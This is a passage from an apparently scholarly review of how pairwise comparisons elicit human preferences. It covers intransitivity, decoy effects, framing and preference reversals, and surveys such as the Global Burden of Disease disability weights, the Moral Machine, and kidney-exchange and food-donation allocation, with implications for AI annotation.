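| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question identifies people with firm preferences, but it can't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, since both give different answers half the time. Letting people abstain separates those two groups, but it can't distinguish people who waver from two camps with firm, opposite preferences. A researcher needs both methods to identify all three cases.

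Only part of the dataset needs repeated questions. If 200 people answer one question twice and 32% of them change their answer, the standard error of that percentage is about 3 points, and the estimate of τ is 0.36, give or take about 0.07. Saravanan and colleagues also ran simulations with 512 ordinary answers per question, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated answers and 64 answers with the option to abstain. Only using both additions together reliably picked the right response in all three cases. The data were generated from their own model, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that real annotators behave this way.

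The rule assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from that person's stable tendency. Someone who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it, which would make wavering look like firm disagreement. A mood that lasts through both questions would have the same effect. The model also assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either outcome when forced to answer. If they tend to pick whichever comes first, the forced choices are even harder to interpret. Some people may also abstain to save effort, which would make a lack of preference seem more common than it is.

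#### What remains unknown

Identifying the kind of disagreement doesn't show how much is at stake. In the grant example, asking people repeatedly would show two firm camps, with τ = 0.64, and nobody would abstain. But their answers would be the same whether the information was worth 10 or 2 to the students who need it.

Linking each person's answers to different questions helps with some other goals. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, when utilities are weighted sums of features, two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions to work out how common each kind of annotator is. A developer could then look for outcomes that are acceptable to every group. This is impossible with one comparison per person, because two opposed groups look the same as general indifference. Halpern and colleagues also cite work that uses response times as a clue to how strongly people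 feel.

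## Experiments on how context changes people's choices

Asking people twice and letting them abstain can help explain an even split, but finding out whether the question itself caused the split requires an experiment. Psychologists and consumer researchers run such experiments by offering different people the same two options and changing something else, such as the wording or the other options on the page. They have also looked for people whose choices form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

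### Loops in one person's choices

A reasonable-looking rule can produce a loop. Suppose an annotator compares three outcomes:

- X: 36 months of life, with pain one day a week
- Y: 38 months, with pain two days a week
- Z: 40 months, with pain three days a week

The annotator treats a difference of two months or less as too small to matter and chooses by pain instead, so they prefer X to Y and Y to Z. But X and Z differ by four months, which does matter, so they prefer Z to X. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people use a rule of this kind.

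Tversky used five gambles, *a* to *e*. The first gave 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so *e* gave 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Each gamble was shown on a card that stated the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made the chances in neighbouring gambles look equal. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers hinted that their preferences formed a loop. Over five weekly sessions, each of them answered all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

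One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but then chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight students. Another student explained afterwards that he took the bigger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. He didn't think this would make his choices circular, though he wasn't sure.

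A second experiment asked students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen students, selected from 36, produced loops in 31% of triples, while wavering alone would have produced about 20%. The students had been told that intellect mattered most and that the scores might not be reliable, which came close to telling them to use the rule. Loops also depended on how far apart the options were. When Tversky screened another 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

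Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that choices like these don't show that anyone's preferences form a loop. They imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. Over many weeks, her choices between the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop form a Condorcet cycle, in which each place is chosen over the next two-thirds of the time. She looks irrational to a student who doesn't know her timetable, which is hidden context, but on any given day her ranking of the three places is consistent.

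Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality, which choices must satisfy if each one comes from some consistent ordering. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it by more than chance would explain. Four of 107 sets of group data from other studies also did, about as many as a 5% test should flag by chance. The researchers then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student violated the inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did with the other prizes.

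Tversky's own test also had a statistical flaw. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant when the test used the correct distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't consider mixtures of orderings as an explanation.

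Passing the triangle test is only weak evidence of consistent preferences, though. Someone who preferred three options in a loop, but chose against that preference a third of the time, would pass. The student with the striking loop also passed, because five orderings in equal shares (*abcde*, *bcdea*, *cdeab*, *deabc* and *eabcd*) would make every link in the loop 80%. But it is hard to see why anyone would rank the gambles *cdeab*. The steps in prize and probability are equal, so a person who cared more about prizes on some days and about odds on others would switch between *abcde* and *edcba*, and would choose the gamble with the bigger prize equally often in every pair. The student chose it 75% of the time between *a* and *b*, but only 15% of the time between *a* and *e*. The rule Tversky had in mind explains this more naturally.

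*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis, 2020) fitted a model in which people compare options one feature at a time to six replications of Tversky's task. The model fitted most people well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity where it predicted. Preference loops therefore seem possible, but mostly with options designed to produce them, in which one feature changes by steps small enough to ignore. Asking about only two options at a time does not prevent loops. A researcher who generates outcomes by changing the length of life a month at a time could produce them by accident.

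### A third option in view

Someone who prefers one beer to another shouldn't change their mind because the shop also stocks a third beer that they don't want. A precise version of this idea is regularity, the condition that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose any existing option. Every mixture of consistent orderings satisfies regularity, because an option that ranks first in a larger set also ranks first in any smaller set that contains it.

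Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, designed an experiment to break this condition. They asked 153 business students to choose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, each described by two attributes. In the beer example, one six-pack was 80 cents cheaper and the other scored 20 points higher for quality. The researchers then added a decoy that was worse than the cheaper beer but not worse in every way than the higher-quality one, such as a beer with the same low price and even lower quality. Very few students chose a decoy, but adding one made the option it resembled more popular, which is known as the attraction effect. For example, students chose one car 44% of the time without a decoy and 66% of the time with one.

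Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller this time, with the favoured option's share falling only from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suggest that some students repeated their first answer. If so, a decoy can influence a later choice between two options even after it has been removed.

In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a new option makes it the middle one, even if no option is clearly inferior. Suppose an annotator is choosing between A, five years with daily pain, and B, three years without pain. Adding ten years with severe pain makes A the middle option. Anyone who likes the new option best presumably preferred A to B, so we would expect it to take its share from A. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted instead that a middle option like A would gain share relative to B. In his experiments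 with consumer products, brands tended to gain share when they became the compromise.

Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option they can best justify. An option is easy to justify if it beats another on every attribute or is a compromise between two others. Consistent with this, both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. A compromise effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives whenever the odds between the two original options change. It violates regularity only if the middle option's own share rises, and Simonson's argument left open whether it would.

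#### When the options are real

The attraction effect became a standard example of irrational choice, but it may depend on describing products with numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested the same decoys using numbers and using pictures. The pictures were a shaded wheel showing the chance of winning each gamble and a photograph of each television's screen. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the option the decoy was meant to help, first without the decoy and then with it.

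| Options | People | Quality or probability as a number | As a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The drop for televisions didn't recur in a repeat with 4,033 web users. The decoy again helped when the choices used numbers and had no effect when they used pictures, although the researchers had to adjust for people who seemed to be answering at random.

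Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five tests that used only numbers, two of five that gave every attribute as a number but added a picture or a verbal description, and none of 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge an attribute for themselves. Adding a mouldy or bruised fruit to a choice between an apple and an orange changed the share of people choosing the fresh fruit of the same kind by at most one percentage point. In one test they found a significant effect in the opposite direction, when adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water cut Volvic's share from 70% to 52%.

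*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 succeeded. That is more than the roughly five expected by chance, but far too few for the effect to be a general law of choice.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect matters mainly because it contradicts theories of choice, whether or not it is common in shops. They also pointed out that it occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already strongly prefer one of the other two options. This is a fair objection to some of the 27 tests. For example, one decoy was jalapeño popcorn, which isn't worse than butter popcorn for people who like jalapeños. But the objection doesn't explain the results for gambles, where people almost never chose the decoy in either format, which suggests that they saw it was worse.

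Later researchers mostly accept the difference between numbers and pictures but disagree about its cause. He and Sternthal (2023), in *Beyond Numbers*, say that the attraction effect is reliable with numerical attributes but not with perceptual ones, which they take as a sign that its mechanism is still unclear. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, note that animals show the effect without numerals, and that people show a weaker version when judging the sizes of shapes. They instead examine whether a visual attribute varies in quantity, like size, or in quality.

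This suggests that decoys are a greater danger in health surveys, which describe outcomes as years and percentages, than in comparisons of written answers. Showing only two options at a time removes the decoy from view, but some AI developers show more. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at once and turned each ranking into pairs, so annotators judged every pair as part of a longer list.

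A decoy can still distort the fit when it isn't shown as a third option. Let A′ be four years with daily pain, one year less than A. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A over B and 60% choose A′ over B. From those two figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 61% will choose A over A′, but almost everyone would, because A′ offers a year less of life and nothing in return. Huber and colleagues noticed that an option which always loses to one rival but sometimes beats another can't be placed on a single scale of this kind. Thurstone's full model can accommodate such an option because it allows the impressions of A and A′ to be highly correlated.

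### Choosing and pricing

Some reversals appear when the options stay the same and only the form of the answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

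Lichtenstein and Slovic paired a safe bet, which offered a high chance of winning a small prize, with a long shot, which offered a low chance of winning a larger one. The two bets in each pair paid almost the same on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets don't start from that amount, so it influences them less.

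The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from careless experiments. In 1979 they repeated the experiments with real payments and other precautions, and the reversals persisted.

Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. This reversal could come from intransitive preferences or from mispricing. To help tell these apart, we can offer them a choice between $4 in cash and each bet. If they prefer the long shot to $4 and $4 to the safe bet, their choices form a loop, so they are intransitive. If they prefer $4 to the long shot, their price of $5 was too high by their own standards. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) concludes that intransitivity can't adequately explain the reversals and that the main cause is overpricing of long shots.

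Procedure invariance, the assumption that two reasonable ways of asking should produce the same order, fails here. Using only two-option choices avoids the contradiction but doesn't show that choice is the right method. The problem returns when researchers combine methods. For example, health economists who use time trade-offs to anchor a scale built from choices assume that the two methods agree. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people what the better of two AI answers is worth. This can't reverse the order within a pair, but the amounts people give might still put extra weight on whatever is easiest to express in money.

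### Lives saved and lives lost

In the most famous wording experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

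Many Labs, a project that repeats well-known psychology experiments, ran this one again with over 6,000 people in 36 samples and published the results in 2014. The wording shifted choices in the same direction as in the original, but the effect was about half as large.

If both versions describe the same outcomes, no single utility function for those outcomes can reproduce both majorities. But people may read the versions differently. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, while "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. Anyone who reads them this way is comparing different outcomes in the two versions, so the answers don't conflict.

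Limiting each question to two options doesn't remove this effect, since both versions already have two options. Answers to a survey worded only in terms of survival may be consistent with each other and still differ from answers to a survey worded in terms of deaths. If half the questions use each wording and nobody records which, the original percentages would average to 47% for the certain programme, which looks like indifference.

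### Together or one at a time

Christopher Hsee found in 1996 that people's preference between two options can reverse when they see both together instead of only one. He asked students how much they would pay for a music dictionary with 10,000 entries that looked new, or one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the first and $20 for the second. Those who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Hsee proposed that this happens because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another number, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

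People gave a price in both cases, so this reversal differs from the one between choosing and pricing. It also doesn't require inconsistent choices, since someone could answer every side-by-side question according to one utility function and every one-at-a-time question according to another. Pairwise comparison always uses side-by-side questions.

Seeing options side by side helps when the differences between them still matter after the choice. A musician who buys the larger dictionary will benefit from the extra entries, so seeing both helps. But two loudspeakers may sound different only when played one after the other, and the buyer will take just one home. Patients likewise live through one outcome, and people who ask an AI system a question usually read one answer. Comparing two answers side by side could give too much weight to differences that a reader would never notice in either one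 alone.

### Are preferences built during the question?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often work out a preference only when asked, using whatever method the question suggests. On this view, the student who prices the long shot higher and then chooses the safe bet isn't misreporting either preference. Alternatively, people may have stable preferences, or a stable set of them, and give different answers because of inattention, mood or changing circumstances, like those of the professor with three classrooms.

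The reversals between choosing and pricing support Slovic's view. If people were wavering between the two bets, they should often reverse in both directions, but nearly all the reversals went one way. Wavering is also a hard way to explain the experiment on lives saved and lost, because the researchers decided which wording people saw, and the majority choice changed with the wording.

Loops are weaker evidence for his view, because most of the data on them fit a mixture of consistent orderings. The attraction effect contradicts such a mixture, but it mostly appears when people judge products from unfamiliar quality scores. They may well have no preference between beers scored 50 and 70 for quality until a third beer helps them form one, but still know whether they prefer cherry or grape Kool-Aid.

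Huber and colleagues' two-week repeat gives a rough idea of how the two explanations might combine. Excluding the few times students chose a decoy, they made about 550 choices with a decoy present, and 109 of these changed when it was gone. In 69 of those cases, the student had chosen the option the decoy was meant to help when it was present, and in the other 40, its rival. If students who waver are equally likely to switch in either direction, wavering accounts for about 80 of the 109 changes. The decoys account for the remaining 29, or 5% of all the choices. Both figures would be too low if some students remembered their first answers and repeated them.

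A defender of stable preferences can also say that the wording changes which concern comes to mind, just as the day of the week changes which building the professor is in. People would then have a stable ordering for each concern, and the wording would determine which one they use. If every question has the same form, this explanation predicts the same answers as Slovic's view.

Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of the utility function if people's answers don't change with the form of the question. Otherwise, more answers in the same form give a more precise estimate of how people respond to that form. A researcher can check whether the form matters by assigning wordings at random and comparing the answers to each pair across wordings, as with the two patients. For a pair that splits people about evenly, reliably detecting a shift of ten percentage points takes about 400 annotators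 per wording. Detecting a shift as large as the one in the 1981 experiment would take a few dozen.

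## Large surveys that compare outcomes in pairs

The largest surveys of outcomes have tens of thousands of annotators, and one has more than two million. Averaging over that many people nearly eliminates random error, but not errors caused by the wording of the question or the choice of annotators.

### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It counts a year of life lost to early death as 1 and a year lived with a health problem as a fraction called the disability weight. The weight is 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death, so it is a reversed utility scale. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts chose the first large set of weights, which covered 483 health states. After criticism of relying on experts,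 Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed the general public for *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*.

Each of 220 health states had a short description, in everyday words, of the symptoms and what the person could no longer do. An annotator read about two imaginary people, each in one of these states, and said which was healthier. In the household surveys, each annotator answered 15 such questions. A computer drew the pairs at random from 108 states that could last a lifetime and took no more than 35 words to describe.

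Interviewers visited randomly selected adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and telephoned others in the United States, reaching 13,902 people in total. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries volunteered to answer on a website. Of these volunteers, 93% had higher education, while 43% of the Bangladeshi respondents had no schooling.

The researchers then fitted the simplest version of Thurstone's model to 379,492 answers. This put all 220 states on one scale from mildest to most severe, but the comparisons alone couldn't show whether the worst state was nearly as bad as death or only a tenth as bad.

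A separate kind of question supplied the missing scale. One of the four versions of the web survey asked people to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness, using 30 of the states. Suppose someone thinks that preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths. The condition's weight is then 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. From such answers the researchers estimated rough weights for the 30 states and fitted a straight line,

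ln( w / (1 − w) ) = a + b · s,

where w is a state's weight and s is its position according to the comparisons. The line let them convert every other position into a weight, with a further averaging step to allow for differences between surveys. The whole relation between illness and death therefore rests on the web volunteers. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would make the same trade-off.

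Mild anaemia had a weight of 0.005, blindness 0.195 and kidney failure on dialysis 0.573. Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, 0.756. Some of these weights had changed a lot. The earlier weight for blindness was 0.60, so ten years of blindness had counted as six lost years of life and now counted as about two.

### How far countries agree

When Salomon and colleagues fitted each survey separately, the results correlated with the pooled fit at 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The web survey, which had the most educated annotators, correlated at 0.89 with the Tanzanian survey, which had the least educated. The researchers saw this as strong evidence against the popular view that judgments about disability vary widely between cultures.

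The correlations show that people in very different places put health states in a similar order, but they are much weaker evidence that the weights themselves are similar. The correlation between two countries would be perfect even if every weight in one were half the weight in the other. Because the list runs from mild hearing loss to severe multiple sclerosis, much of the correlation comes from everyone agreeing that multiple sclerosis is worse. Each survey was also part of the pooled data it was compared with, which raises the correlations a little.

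*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a later survey of 37,318 people in Japan, found weights that correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from the anchoring, since the Japanese respondents answered their own set of questions about life-saving programmes. The low correlation for Bangladesh doesn't necessarily mean that Bangladeshis value health differently, because the answers there were the noisiest of any survey.

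*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) updated the global weights by adding 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden to the original data. This brought the total to over 60,000 but didn't improve coverage of Asia. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who surveyed the Chinese province of Anhui, still consider it unsettled whether weights can be universal. National studies also don't all anchor their weights to the 0-to-1 scale in the same way. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) kept the paired comparisons but used a more flexible curve to convert them to that scale, so its weights can differ from the 2012 ones even where the comparisons agree.

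### What the descriptions leave out

The descriptions leave out the imaginary person's job, family and country. This was partly deliberate, because Salomon and colleagues wanted to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare. Blindness may do far more damage to someone's life in a country without disability insurance, but by their definition the loss of health is the same.

The drawback is that the weights measure how healthy people judge someone to be, which is narrower than how good the outcome is. The weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. Someone who badly wants children could dread infertility more than chronic back pain and still sincerely say that an infertile person is healthier than someone with chronic back pain. A government that used the weights as utilities would conclude that infertility hardly matters.

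The outcomes included only one circumstance, treatment. Losing both legs has a weight of 0.051 with treatment and 0.494 without it, about a tenfold difference. This is the economists' method of making the situation part of the outcome.

Other omissions were accidental. Complete hearing loss had a weight of only 0.033, and the researchers suspected that annotators would have judged it more severe if the description had mentioned anxiety or depression. The 2015 study added such emotional effects to the description, and the weight rose to 0.215. Another revised description raised the weight of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck from 0.047 to 0.296. Changing a few words in these descriptions shifted the weights by more than most of the differences between countries.

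Salomon and colleagues point out that short descriptions could bias the comparison between countries in either direction. If a description leaves out a detail that people would weigh differently, they appear to agree. Annotators may also fill in missing details from their own surroundings. One might imagine a blind person in Lima and another a blind person in a village on Pemba Island, and the difference in circumstances would then look like a difference in judgment.

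### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine varied the situation in which people compared outcomes. Visitors to the website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people. Each session had 13 accidents, built around nine factors, including the number of people, their age, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

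For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other features of the accident. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, which means that in a choice between a young group and an old group, they spared the young group about 75% of the time.

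An average like this depends on the mix of accidents. For example, people might care less about age when the young pedestrians are jaywalking, and the 49 points combine lawful and unlawful crossings. The website recorded the details of each accident, so a researcher can separate these cases, but can't measure the effect of factors the website never varied. Every outcome was certain, with no probability of injury or survival, and the characters had no history beyond their picture.

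The researchers also grouped countries with similar answers. They described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine preferences, then merged the most similar countries step by step. This produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Sophos' *self driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) lists Latin America and some territories with French influence in the Southern cluster. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one.

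The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but they exaggerate how sharply countries divide. A procedure that merges countries step by step will produce clusters from almost any data. Awad and colleagues also standardised each preference before clustering, so a preference on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ a lot.

#### Who answered, and what they could say

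Visitors found the website themselves and weren't selected to represent their countries, and the number of respondents ranged from 101 in one country to 448,125 in another. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection and say that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as definitive. They found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion affected the strength of preferences only slightly and never reversed one. The clusters also broadly match an existing map of world cultures based on other surveys. These findings are decent evidence for the direction of the main preferences but weaker evidence for their size, since only 492,921 people filled in the questionnaire about themselves, and visitors to a website about self-driving cars that kill people may be unusual in ways that the questionnaire didn't cover.

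Another objection is that the forced choice kept visitors from answering that the car should treat everyone alike. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a study published in 2020, and most chose it for characteristics such as age and gender. One reply is that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and if everyone had done so, the effect of age would have been zero instead of 49 points.

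Both results can be right, because someone may think it better that the child survives and also think that no car should choose its victims by age. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took the second view in 2017 and proposed prohibiting any distinction based on personal features. Comparisons of outcomes give evidence about which outcome people consider better, but to learn which rule people want a machine to follow, a researcher has to ask about rules.

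### From individual models to a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine answers to build a system that could choose for the car. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. For each voter, they fitted a utility function that is a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of girls, the number of doctors and whether the pedestrians have a green light, and then they averaged the weights over all voters. In an emergency, the car would score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one.

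The researchers prove that holding a vote at that point would give the same result. They treat the averaged model as a population whose rankings vary at random around the average utilities, as in Thurstone's simplest model. In such a population, the outcome with the highest average utility wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never harms an outcome for rising in someone's ranking. These rules include plurality, Borda and Copeland. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later proved that many other rules have similar properties in this setting.

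The averaging avoids the problem of choosing a voting rule only by assuming that responses vary randomly around a single average. That choice mattered a great deal when Borda and the majority disagreed about X and Y. In that example, two groups had consistent but opposed rankings, which a single average with random noise cannot represent.

Averaging also gives more weight to voters who answer more consistently, because the unit of utility depends on random error. Suppose two voters favour swerving by 0.7 and would choose it 76% of the time, while a third favours staying on course by 2 and would choose that 98% of the time. The average utility favours staying on course by 0.2, although two of the three voters prefer to swerve.

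Such reversals seem to be rare in the actual data. Noothigattu and colleagues used 3,000 test dilemmas to compare the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner computed from rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when dilemmas had two options and 95.1% of the time when they had ten. If the individual models are right, this is good evidence that averaging loses little.

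It is much less clear whether they are right. The average voter made only 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. With so few answers, many sets of weights will usually fit perfectly, and the likelihood can keep rising as the weights grow, just as it did for an outcome that nobody chose. In a simulation with ten features, the researchers' method identified the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. The researchers couldn't run this check on the Moral Machine, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a proper vote.

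They reply that the voters' errors mostly cancel in the average, and that later work improved the individual models by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each voter's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If the pictures lead most people to overlook the traffic light, adding more voters won't correct the error. The researchers also accept that including gender and profession as features is contentious. They suggest summarising the voters with several models instead of one, which would fit better with the several distinct orderings that Chawla and colleagues found in Moral Machine answers.

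### Kidney exchange

A patient with a willing but incompatible kidney donor can swap donors with another patient in the same position. Several countries use algorithms to find the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the algorithm has to pick one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used pairwise comparisons to break these ties.

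They began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk which characteristics of a patient should count. Age was the most common suggestion (80 people, with 10 saying it should not count), followed by health-related behaviour and general health. They dropped having dependents because only 18 people were in favour of it. The prompt had given age as an example, which probably increased its lead.

The researchers gave each of the three characteristics two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The combinations describe eight patients. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of patients. Half of them saw each pair in the opposite order, to guard against any effect of position on the screen.

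| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score | Utility (logarithm of score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63% | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56% | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 | −3.73 |
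| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24% | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 | −5.89 |

Everyone compared every pair, so the share of comparisons won is the Borda score, and the fitted utilities follow the same order. The researchers also fitted a version with one weight per characteristic. In that version, being 70 lowers a patient's utility by 2.42, heavy drinking by 2.03 and past cancer by 1.23. (The published table seems to have swapped three pairs of rows, since the scores are consistent with adding up weights only if one swaps them back.)

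Freedman and colleagues chose to use the scores only to break ties. Their annotators never compared different numbers of patients, and using the scores to decide such cases would have absurd consequences. Four young light drinkers with past cancer have a lower total score (0.94) than one healthy young light drinker, so an algorithm that maximised the total would save the one instead of the four. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise say of the method that if 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much.

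In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, the top patient type matched nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Nearly all of this change was among pairs with a hard-to-match combination of blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because the others usually found a match anyway. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, hardly changed the matches. The difficulty of measuring utility gaps therefore mattered little here, because the matches depended almost entirely on the ranking.

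The comparisons gave only three facts about each patient. The annotators had no medical advice on how much a past skin cancer shortens life, so they may have disagreed about prognosis rather than values. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and don't recommend using the weights in a real exchange. Each annotator saw each pair only once, so the study didn't measure how stable their answers were. Other researchers have since asked people the same kidney-allocation questions repeatedly.

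By the fitted scores, about 91% of people would choose a healthy young light drinker over a healthy young heavy drinker. But *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm that breaks ties by these pooled scores will choose the light drinker every time. The paper instead learns a distribution of preferences and draws from it during matching, so the minority's ranking sometimes decides. Whether this is fairer is debatable, because it gives the heavy drinker a chance but makes the result for two patients depend partly on a random draw.

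### Food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and must choose which of hundreds of organisations gets each donation. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a system for making this choice, in 2019. It uses much the same method as the Moral Machine system, but its voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the result (donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff), according to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both systems.

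The voters compared pairs of possible recipients described by features such as travel time and the poverty of the area. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. For each donation, every voter's model ranks the recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. Lee and colleagues gave the groups unequal voting power, with the staff getting the most. Comparison data could not have settled how to divide that power, because it depends on whose preferences should count.

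Keeping the individual models avoids the averaging step, and with a few dozen voters it takes little computing time. Lee and colleagues report that taking part improved the fairness of the procedure and the resulting distribution of food. Building the system also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions. The features convey much of the context that matters, because drivers and food banks know from experience what a long trip or a poor neighbourhood involves. But these voters also have an interest in the result, and a recipient organisation could gain by answering strategically.

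### Asking how many times better

In *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, the researcher Nuño Sempere describes his Utility Function Extractor, a small web application. A user sees two items and says how many times as valuable one is as the other, so the answers give the strength of each preference directly. The items could be research papers, grants, or benefits such as saving a life and doubling someone's income. The user decides what "valuable" means, which leaves an important part of the context unstated.

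The application sorts the items by merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones and so needs far fewer questions than comparing every pair. Sempere counts it as an advantage that loops can't occur, but that is because merge sort skips the comparisons that would reveal them. Their absence is therefore not evidence of consistency.

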